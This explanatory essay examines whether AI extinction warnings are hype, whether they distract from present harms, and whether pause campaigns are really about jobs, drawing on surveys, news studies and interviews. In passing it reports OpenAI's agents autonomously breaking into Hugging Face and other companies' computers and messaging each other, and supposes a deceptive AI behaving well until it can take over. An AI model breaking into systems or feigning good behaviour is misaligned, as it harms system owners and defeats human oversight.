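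An essay in the British magazine Prospect made this argument in autumn 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The essayist was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where the claims of doom came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." According to the essay, the industry has spent years building a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and boosters and doomers both spread this myth by proclaiming the technology's awesome power.

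The essayist adds that these men now seem to believe the myth themselves. This differs from the charge of regulatory capture, which usually assumes that the speaker knows what he is doing. A frightened, honest researcher can exaggerate what AI can do, and his warning will have the same effect as a cynic's. Some of these critics write of "fearmongering", but most of their argument requires only alarmism, which can be sincere.

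The view also includes two claims about effects, which can be tested without knowing the speakers' motives: that warnings bring AI companies money and the interest of governments, and that they draw attention away from people AI is harming now.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined a word for the first of these worries, "criti-hype", meaning criticism that both depends on hype and adds to it. As *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) summarises his argument, critics often hype the technologies they attack, which makes the dangers look bigger.

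A shop might install cameras whose maker claims they can spot a thief from his facial expression. The software does little better than chance, and guards search innocent customers because of it. A worried critic who writes that shops can now read our minds has believed the maker's advertising, given the maker free publicity and missed the customers who need help.

Something similar happened when the European Union drafted its AI Act and had to deal with emotion AI, software marketed as able to detect people's feelings from their faces, voices or bodies. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that can't do what their sellers claim, recounts that early drafts focused on the fear of mass emotional manipulation. That fear assumes the software works. Campaigners later got the drafters to focus on the harm that emotion AI was actually doing. A rule written only to prevent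 mass manipulation would not have covered people assessed with such software in job interviews and criminal investigations.

Vinsel aims the criticism at progressive academics as well as at people who talk of extinction. In a 2024 essay that NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he complained that these academics denounce the harms of technology in public and then study whatever new invention is fashionable, even if hardly anyone uses it yet. He has applied the idea to AI doom as a guest on the podcast that accompanies Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

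A warning is criti-hype only if the claim it repeats is inflated. Hanna and Bender compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls, the toy that gives stock answers to any question. That comparison has looked wrong since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The hack doesn't prove that AI could kill everybody, so a critic can still say that forecasts of extinction go far beyond it. But she can no longer say that people who describe these systems as powerful are just repeating advertisements.

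Prospect makes a better argument about the companies' goal. They usually define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to match people at any cognitive task, but when someone asks whether that includes empathy, the answer tends to be no. The essayist concludes that AGI is a loose collection of abilities that companies think they can build and sell, and that the term has no scientific meaning as a description of human intelligence. This is a stronger reason to distrust announcements that AGI is near than to dismiss the danger, since a system doesn't need empathy to break into a computer.

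### Do warnings bring in money and government interest?

Gary Marcus's *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) makes the fullest case that warnings have backfired. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are less capable than their makers claim. He thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, and that even ten or twenty years would not be much time to prepare. He criticizes people who said that AGI was almost here, writing that they wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead.

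Marcus argues that the people who announced that language models would soon change the world gave the companies "essentially free publicity", which was more persuasive because these people seemed independent. Companies grew rich on the promise of AGI. Officials in Washington heard the same message and concluded that the nation's survival depended on the technology. When Amodei refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control, Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, turned against Anthropic and got a more permissive contract from Altman. Marcus fears that armed forces will now use unreliable software in war and that many people will die. He also fears that nobody will listen to the next warning if the first ones prove false.

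He borrows part of this from the writer Casey Mock, who argues that campaigners imagined governments would respond sensibly to careful arguments and didn't consider what a reckless official might do after hearing that AI was the hinge of history. This is a serious point, because somebody who learns that a weapon is uniquely dangerous may decide to ban it or to get it before anyone else does.

Marcus offers no measurements, though, and he hedges his key claim, writing that Hegseth was aggressive "perhaps in part because of the hype". A defence secretary might want unrestricted use of any tool his staff found useful, whatever campaigners said. Investors, too, had other sources of information, including the companies' sales and the companies' own promises, such as the "virtuous cycle" in Anthropic's share-sale papers.

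One of his supporting arguments has also weakened. The essay includes a passage from an unpublished draft of summer 2025, in which he wrote that language models failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess, and that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" where they truly acted without human intervention. A year later OpenAI's agents acted without it on a scale that alarmed their makers. His complaint about reliability still holds, because those agents broke into strangers' computers.

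Other writers are just as confident about the link with investment and offer no more proof. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* claimed that the spectre of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats one co-author's earlier claim that rich countries' fear of extinction increases investment in the digital economy at the expense of poorer countries.

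Warnings about AI and investment in it rose in the same years. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news coverage before and after the chatbot's release, sorting sentences by the kind of situation they describe. The share of sentences about warnings rose as much as threefold. But ChatGPT itself could have produced both the alarm and the investment, because it showed millions of people, including investors, what the technology could do. Testing whether warnings themselves attract investment would require finding cases in which warnings grew but the products did not change, and checking whether investment still rose.

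There is direct evidence for one small part of the claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) found in survey experiments that people who read headlines about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. So warnings can make AI look more powerful, at least as a danger. But the experiments did not test whether people became more willing to invest in an AI company or to have the army use its products, and a more frightened reader might prefer to regulate the company. The claim that warnings made the industry richer is still a conjecture, though a plausible one in the case of governments that already think of AI as an arms race.

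### The argument from limited attention

The distraction claim is better developed. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make it in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a reply to the one-sentence statement of May 2023. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that researchers and funders can't cover everything. People also take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to focus on one subject. If that subject is superintelligence, fewer people will work on privacy, biased decisions or the effect of AI on workers.

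They compare the danger to an asteroid strike. A large one could end humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing it, because it's unlikely and clean energy is more urgent. Rogue AI belongs in the same category, in their view. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and an economy that could run without people is a long way off. Humans would therefore pass several checkpoints at which they could see the danger growing and act. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. If doom is such good advertising, he was an odd person to argue against it, though one executive's opinion isn't company strategy.)

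The philosopher Huw Price (2024) disputes this kind of argument in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the risk was closer to 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price suggests that a danger to the whole species should be less likely than that, so anyone who dismisses it needs to be extremely sure of being right.

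Richards and colleagues anticipated the objection, which they compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell makes it rational to believe in God. By that reasoning, a big enough disaster would always take priority, however small its probability. Price accepts that this would be a fair complaint if the probabilities were tiny, but answers that the figures experts give for AI are nowhere near tiny. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how likely the catastrophe is. Heavy spending on it is a distraction if it's as unlikely as an asteroid strike, but hardly one if the chance is several per cent.

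Price's principle shows that a government should take a danger seriously, but it doesn't settle how many inspectors should move from checking hiring software to working on that danger. Somebody could accept everything he says about *Challenger* and still want most of the money spent on reducing present harms.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and let nobody take part twice. They registered their hypotheses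 in advance, which makes it harder to search the data for a convenient result afterwards.

Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various extinction-type dangers, present harms and benefits. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

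If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, people should rate those harms lower after reading the headlines. The table shows whether they did. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses the researchers tested. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

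| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
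| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. That result deserves some weight, but it didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement rather than one from each category. The only result that clearly passed the threshold points the other way, since participants in the first experiment thought AI more capable of causing present harms too after reading about extinction.

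The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On the ten-point scale, the rise was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. Participants in every group of the third experiment still thought present harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction stories raise concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms.

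This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present. Even for the public, the evidence is limited, because participants read five short texts once and answered straight away, whereas newspaper readers may see such stories for years.

### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

The experiments can't test the version of the argument that Richards and colleagues care about most, which concerns institutions. A voter can take both biased software and extinction seriously, but a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days between topics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,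 who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave well-documented social and environmental harms in a "visibility gap".

Newsrooms are the easiest of these institutions to check. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) gathered English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that described negative effects and used GPT-4o to sort those effects into categories. An article could count in more than one category.

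Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of the articles, compared with about 25% for economic harms, including lost jobs, 13.6% for privacy problems and 13.0% for discrimination. These figures are evidence against the claim that existential risk has crowded out other harms in the press. Environmental damage is the exception that should concern people on the safety side, because only 1.86% of the articles mentioned it, about a quarter as many as mentioned existential risk. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same team looked at six countries using different categories and again found that social and economic harms got the most coverage overall. The two studies draw on overlapping material, so the second adds little independent support.

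Counting articles has its problems. GPT-4o put about 15% of a hand-checked sample into plainly wrong categories, many articles behind paywalls are missing, and a story at the top of the front page counts the same as one nobody read. The articles also predate the 2025 superintelligence statement and the coverage of Coxon's resignation. And a small share of coverage doesn't rule out displacement, since reporters might have written even more about discrimination if they had never heard of extinction. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* suggests a subtler problem. After the chatbot's release, journalists referred more often to "AI risks" and "AI dangers" without saying which ones they meant, which gives readers and regulators little to act on.

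The evidence on whether extinction warnings distract legislators is mostly anecdotal, and it goes both ways. Hanna and Bender point to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary promises about the most significant risks. The two critics call these promises toothless and say that they hint at apocalypse instead of real dangers. But a House of Lords committee that considered the same fears still put nearer problems first, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. It called the fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from those problems, while acknowledging that catastrophe could not be ruled out.

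A proper test of the finite-attention argument would count the hearings, staff and grants that a legislature or research funder gives to work on discrimination or labour, before and after a wave of extinction warnings. It would then compare them with places where the warnings got little notice. If money for this work and for work on extinction risk rose together, that would count heavily against the argument. Counts of news stories can't settle the question, because a newspaper can expand its coverage more easily than a parliament can extend its schedule.

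### Rules that could serve both purposes

AI safety advocates often reply that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. Price says that good regulation has to deal with both, and that the quarrel between the two camps has itself been an unnecessary distraction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other existential risks worse.

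The best example of a rule that both camps support comes from their first exchange. The 2023 pause letter proposed provenance and watermarking systems, which record where content came from or hide a signal in it, so that people can tell AI output from authentic content. In their hostile reply, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors agreed with this proposal and said they had made the same one in 2021. A watermark can help a woman prove that a pornographic video of her is fake, and it could help an official recognise a forged order from a superior, whether a swindler or an out-of-control AI system had produced it. The critics included synthetic media among the harms they said the letter ignored, so on that point at least they were unfair to it.

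Richards and colleagues agree that some rules serve both aims, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Other rules serve one aim at the expense of the other. A government worried about runaway AI might forbid companies to publish powerful models and their training data, which would make it harder for researchers to examine those models for bias and make small firms more dependent on a few large ones. Watermarks also leave some harms unaddressed, such as when police arrest a man because face-recognition software misidentified him, or when an employer's software cuts an hour from a worker's pay.

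## The view that calls for a pause are really about jobs

Some critics think that people who call for a pause and talk about catastrophe are mainly worried about job displacement, and wouldn't be calling for one if they expected work to stay as it is. A worker whose employer's software cuts an hour from his pay, for example, has a reason to want AI restrained that has nothing to do with extinction.

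The claim appears mostly in casual remarks. Films For Action's video *AI Panic Isn’t New — or About AI* says that automation has now reached "the people who shape public debate", and that panic grows louder when such people feel vulnerable. A reader commenting at the online magazine The Argument thought professionals talk about their livelihoods because that threat is easy to name, but are really hurt by seeing the business owners they consider rivals win. Both were explaining the general mood about AI, not the demands of pause campaigners.

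Published versions of this view tend to be milder. Trelysa Long, in *AI Is a Productivity Engine for the US Economy*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation, writes that "misguided fears" about jobs, inequality and consumer demand "underpin calls to pause AI development and deployment". The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo (2026), in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*, complained that lost jobs and rising utility bills made some of his colleagues want to slow or stop AI development. His example was Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, who had called for a moratorium on building data centres, which AI runs on. Long and Liccardo think people who want a pause are wrong about the economy, but don't accuse them of hiding what they fear.

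### What each version predicts

"It's really about jobs" can mean at least three things, and each would leave different evidence.

| Claim | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Pause advocates fear for their own jobs | Support comes mainly from people whose work AI can do, and fades once their income is safe. Their demands concern the use of AI at work. |
| Other people's jobs are one reason among several | Advocates name job loss openly beside other dangers. If jobs looked safe, they would still want a pause, though perhaps less urgently. |
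| Campaigners use job loss to recruit for a cause they hold on other grounds | They talk to the public about work and to each other about extinction, and they test which themes persuade. |

Pause advocates' demands fit poorly with the idea that they fear for their own jobs. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left existing products in use, so a translator losing work to GPT-4 would have gained nothing from it. Hinton was 75 when he left Google that year to speak about the dangers of AI, and he had little need to protect his career. Fear of losing work also doesn't reliably lead people to make political demands. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which Americans who read that AI would soon threaten jobs did not ask for new policies.

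The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a better example for the critics, because automated AI research would replace AI researchers before almost anyone else. But Anthropic employees hold shares worth an estimated average of nearly $44 million per person. Although holdings vary widely, many of these employees could lose more from a slowdown that hurt the share price than from losing their salaries.

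### The evidence for recruitment

Campaigners know that job loss is nearer than extinction and much easier to picture. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the themes most likely to get them to act. Extinction came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that this is because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. Two of the researchers are from the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI. The team advises campaigners to talk about everyday harms, so that voters demand rules that would also reduce the larger risks.

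Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a similar sequence. The firm tested messages about AI on focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans in July and August. The story that worked with all of them began with current problems such as job loss, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and ended with catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to show how many voters would respond like this, but the recommendation shows that people who design such messages see job loss as a good place to begin.

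Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company, accuses some organisations of surveying the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter from spring 2026, he argues that warnings of extinction have failed to persuade people and predicts a flood of other messages against AI. He respects those who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them.

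Ng is right that this happens, but it isn't always dishonest. A doctor who wants a patient to quit smoking for the sake of his lungs may talk about the price of cigarettes because the patient cares about money. She misleads him only if she lies about the price. Trippenbach and colleagues come closer to dishonesty when they discuss a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that such a vivid story can make people think these deaths are more common than they are, but they still consider such stories useful for raising concern, "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who followed that advice without giving any figures would be spreading a fear he had reason to think was exaggerated, even if every story was true.

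Large campaign groups do talk about jobs. Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, says in its *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* that AI "is already erasing human jobs". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the safety movement's new allies, including unions, don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

Sanders combines worry about jobs with worry about humanity's future more visibly than anyone. He wanted the data-centre moratorium "to slow it down" and give democracy time to catch up, according to John Nichols in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It’s Time for a Luddite Renaissance*. By September 2026 he was asking for a pause on AI development itself. His *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026) begins with the messages that OpenAI's runaway agents had sent each other. He then introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence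 and pause other advanced AI development until new federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In a Senate speech on 2 December, he said that many millions of jobs could be lost but that his greatest concern was the future of the human race, Yeni Şafak reports in *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

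In *Bernie Sanders Uses AI Extinction Fears to Push for Government Regulation*, Mary Chastain (2026) suspects Sanders of nearly the opposite tactic from the one Ng describes. She thinks the extinction talk helps to sell regulation, which she says could strengthen the monopolies he claims to oppose. Sanders has wanted to restrain big companies for decades, so the suspicion isn't absurd. But a ban on superintelligence would be an odd choice for a politician who only wanted to protect jobs, since employers could keep replacing people with the AI they already have.

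### PauseAI's appeal to workers

PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job*, a page prepared for the group's website, opens with the threat to the reader's job, listing lawyers, teachers, drivers and translators among the people the labs want to replace. It then calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg" and moves on to automated decisions about loans, bail and medical diagnoses, and finally to the possibility of extinction. PauseAI wants a pause on the most dangerous systems until their builders can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. The group plans to build coalitions with unions, parents' associations and health workers, but it states near the end of the page, "This is not a campaign to save any one job."

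The disclaimer is accurate, because PauseAI's proposed pause wouldn't stop an employer from using a model that is already on sale. A translator who joins to keep her job may be disappointed, but nobody has tricked her, since the page explains the wider aim before asking her to do anything. The opening is less careful. It says the labs are explicitly racing to automate every job on the planet, but the OpenAI mission statement it quotes refers only to "most economically valuable work".

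PauseAI puts extinction first when it addresses people who already worry about AI safety. It tells them that politicians have no voters who care about existential risk, and that it is building such a constituency and pushing "the catastrophic risk frame" into the mainstream. If the recruitment version were right, we would expect this difference in emphasis, but we would also expect PauseAI to hide its real aim from newcomers, and it doesn't.

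### A proposal to use unrest over automation

The boldest plan for using job loss comes from the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*. They start from the view that humanity may need a long-lasting ban on advanced AI research to survive. Other philosophers had suggested letting AI accidents happen and using the public's alarm to win a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred find this ethically doubtful and unreliable. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a huge one might come too late for a ban to help. A deceptive AI system might also behave well until it was strong enough to take over, leaving no warning.

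They propose to use mass unemployment instead. If AI replaces workers quickly, people will need time to find work or retrain, and some will give up because they expect AI to take the next job too. Unions could turn the resulting anger into an international movement. Governments would then freeze AI at a level that no longer threatened jobs, which would protect everyone from extinction as a side effect.

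The plan works only if displacement is fast. When it's gradual, new jobs appear, governments quiet discontent with small concessions, and workers blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might temporarily support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections and a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion", they write.

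They call such strategies "at the very least, ethically dubious", but defend this one as less bad than exploiting accidents, because society normally lets firms replace workers with machines. That defence leaves out the purpose. A firm that automates a warehouse wants cheaper deliveries, and the harm to its workers is a side effect. This plan depends on the harm, and the people pursuing it would also be arguing against the benefits that might relieve it.

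The authors list several practical dangers themselves. Unemployed experts might help to misuse AI, angry voters might choose an authoritarian, and international tension might rise. The strategy would also need one group to speed up automation while another organised the workers it hurt, and it would fail if the workers found out. (Publishing it in a journal doesn't help.)

The worst problem may be that AI could become dangerous before it causes mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that developers need profitable products to attract investors, so widespread automation will probably come first. The events of 2026 don't support this, since OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, before any mass unemployment, and investors had already committed enormous sums. The attack also alarmed politicians, though few people lost their jobs because of it, so warnings from accidents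 may be less rare than the two philosophers feared.

The paper proves that somebody has seriously proposed using workers' anger to prevent extinction, but not that any campaign group does so in the way it describes. PauseAI seeks support from unions, but it campaigns to slow AI down, while the paper's plan would require someone to speed it up.

### What the Luddites wanted

Critics often call anyone who wants AI slowed a Luddite, meaning someone who hates machines irrationally. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Many were skilled and had worked with machines for years. In Nottinghamshire, stocking knitters smashed the frames of employers who cut pay or hired untrained workers to make shoddy goods, and often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rate. In Yorkshire, the croppers,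 who finished woollen cloth by hand, did want to get rid of the machines that did their work. Textile workers had also asked Parliament to enforce old laws protecting their trades. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death.

The Luddites' demands resemble a union's negotiations over AI at work more than a campaign for a pause. They were fighting over machines already in the workshop and didn't fear human extinction. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* accepts the label proudly, arguing that companies and governments have drafted ordinary people into the AI race without their consent. Sanders rejects the label, and so do the pause advocates in People's World's *Is AI’s brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* treats his moratorium as the old fear of mechanisation, but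 it also responds separately to his worry about AI becoming smarter than people, which is fairer than just calling him a Luddite.

Calling supporters of a pause "Luddites" is also a weaker argument than critics suppose. Economies grew richer after mechanisation, but the croppers' trade had nearly vanished within a generation, as the croppers had said it would.

### Why a worry about work need not be a disguise

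The 2023 letter includes a question about automating away all the jobs, so its authors' concern about work can hardly be a hidden motive. National Review's *AI Apocalypticism Is a Thinly Veiled Fund-Raising Pitch* quoted that question while accusing the letter's supporters of wanting taxpayers' money.

Job loss can also be a good reason to go more slowly. Suppose AI eliminates 10% of jobs and everybody who loses one takes a year to find another. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, about 1% of workers are out of work because of AI at any time. If they all come within two years, it's about 5%. This is an argument for slowing the adoption of AI, or for paying people while they retrain, but a short halt in training new models would do little for people who lose their jobs.

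Katja Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, connects the two fears more closely. She imagines AI agents that are better than people at everything and pursue goals nobody intended. People get what they want from the world by earning wages, investing, persuading others and participating in politics. If AI agents outdo people at all of these, people lose control without a robot uprising, and unemployment is only the most visible sign. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, similarly told People's World that "labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power".

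A reader of Grace's essay objected that unemployment alone wouldn't kill everyone, because if one man owned all the machines, he and his family would still eat. Grace had already accepted that humans would probably not go extinct if they lost only their jobs. Her argument depends on AI systems having aims of their own. If they obey their owners, mass unemployment could produce terrible inequality without causing extinction. But someone who shares her view of AI can talk about both jobs and extinction without using one as a cover for the other.

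### Whether the fear is well founded

Calling for a pause out of worry about jobs is hardly a fault if AI is about to put millions of people out of work. If it isn't, people who warn of mass job losses are spreading a false alarm, even if they are open about their concern. Andreessen, whose essay on Baptists and bootleggers accused AI executives of self-interest, thinks the alarm is false. In April 2026 he declared that "'AI job loss' narratives are all fake" and predicted a jobs boom. The next month, Common Dreams contrasted his claim with cuts of 8,000 jobs at Meta and about 17% of the staff at Intuit, and with his own praise for bots that never get sick or file "HR complaints".

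The layoffs don't refute him, because Meta and Intuit may have cut staff to pay for AI rather than because AI had taken over the work. Meta also moved thousands of people into AI roles, and Intuit wanted to concentrate on the technology. Ng points out in *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market* that a company that hired too many people during the pandemic looks smarter if it blames AI for its layoffs. Blaming AI also helps the companies that sell it, because they can easily charge $10,000 for a tool that replaces an employee paid $100,000 a year.

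Employment data are better evidence than announcements. Sterri and Skjelbred cite research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues as a sign that automation may have begun. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen relative to that of other workers. However, LinkedIn's chief economist estimates that AI has led to around 1.3 million new job postings, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Both could be true if AI creates work for experienced people while making some professions harder to enter.

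Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ more than the data do. Sean Higgins (2026), in *Don't Panic*, written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, notes that most people worked on farms 150 years ago and that machines replaced much of their labour without causing mass unemployment. But that change took generations, so it offers little comfort to anyone who expects AI to replace as much labour in a decade. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, thinks AI will probably displace 10% of jobs within ten years, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. Amodei has warned of 10% to 20% unemployment within five years. Teddy Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues that governments should prepare now without waiting to learn which forecast is right.

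Warnings about jobs can be advertising too. Parmy Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, thinks technology leaders switched from saying their products could cause extinction to saying they could take jobs. In Asia Times, the economics writer Noah Smith connects the public's turn against AI with this sales pitch. The industry has begun to drop it. Gizmodo's *The CEOs Are No Longer Publicly Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* (2026) quotes one AI executive as "delighted to be wrong" because fewer entry-level office jobs had disappeared than he expected.

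## What pause advocates say moves them and what their conduct shows

People who campaign for a pause say they believe advanced AI may kill everyone and are warning others, as anyone with that belief would. PauseAI's *FAQ* describes most of the group's members as techno-optimists. The group says many of them help to develop AI or love gadgets, and had been excited about what AI could do for humanity, so they found it hard to accept that it might be an existential risk.

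PauseAI also answers the suspicion that AI companies invented the danger. It points to people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had been warning about it since the early 2000s, when they "had no AI tech to push". The companies began talking about it much later. On 16 May 2023, when senators asked Altman about an old blog post in which he had discussed the danger, he talked about jobs and the economy. By PauseAI's account, OpenAI first mentioned existential risk in one of its own posts on 22 May. Hinton had left Google three weeks earlier, and PauseAI had already announced its first protest outside OpenAI.

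Altman's old post is a problem for this argument. He wrote it in 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, so he too had nothing to sell when he warned people, and he then built the company that the protesters were standing outside. An early warning is good evidence that the belief came before the money, but it doesn't show how the same person will behave once there is money to be made. The argument also applies only to people who warned early. PauseAI didn't exist before 2023, and by then the cause already had donors and paid jobs.

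### Asking the signatories of the pause letter

In spring 2023 Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some signatories of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter why they had signed it. They describe the project in *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, 143 emails in all, and received 37 contributions. They spoke to 21 signatories and offered the others online questionnaires. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

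Almost none of these signatories had much hope of getting a six-month pause when they signed, and several doubted that a pause was the right step. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter's request and the reasons given for it were both wrong. Another signatory admitted to not having read the whole letter.

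They signed to get the attention of developers, governments or the public. Peter Reiner, who teaches psychiatry at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Several thought the press had distorted the public's picture of AI and wanted to correct it.

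Many interviewees were frightened because nobody understood how the new models worked and companies were releasing them anyway. Winfield called this "just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine a railway company that moved fast and broke things. Interviewees also worried about false information, fraud with cloned voices, people growing attached to chatbots, AI in war, the power of a few companies, and the badly paid workers who label data and screen disturbing posts. Very few mentioned the environment.

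Most interviewees mentioned job displacement, though some took it much more seriously than others. A few talked about it in personal terms. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, said that AI's progress felt personal because he writes and does mathematics, and that he felt "vaguely threatened". People who talked about work usually had other worries too. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, worried that mass unemployment could lead to violence and that AI might help someone make a toxic substance that could kill large numbers of people.

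These answers fit the mildest version of the claim about jobs, in which other people's work is one reason among several. They fit the charge of fear-mongering about extinction poorly, because most of the people asked didn't expect extinction. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, took the possibility very seriously and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

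The answers are also awkward for the people who wrote the letter. Newspapers reported the number and eminence of the signatories, and a reader could easily have concluded that a thousand experts feared losing control of civilisation. But Vardi, who signed it, thought that "Doomsday is not upon us". Someone who signs a warning he considers overdone, to publicise a different danger, is arguably closer to fear-mongering than someone who is sincerely terrified. Rosman made the fair defence that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that, on balance, it matched his views.

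The study is weak evidence, as the two students who wrote it acknowledge. They wrote it for a university course, and nobody peer-reviewed it. About three-quarters of the people they emailed didn't reply, and signatories with unusual reasons may have been more eager to explain themselves. The students don't give the numbers behind "most" or "a large majority". They let the interviewees approve how the paper represented them, which protected people from misquotation but also let them make an unflattering motive sound better. The study was done when GPT-4 was new, and some of the same people may be more frightened now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers.

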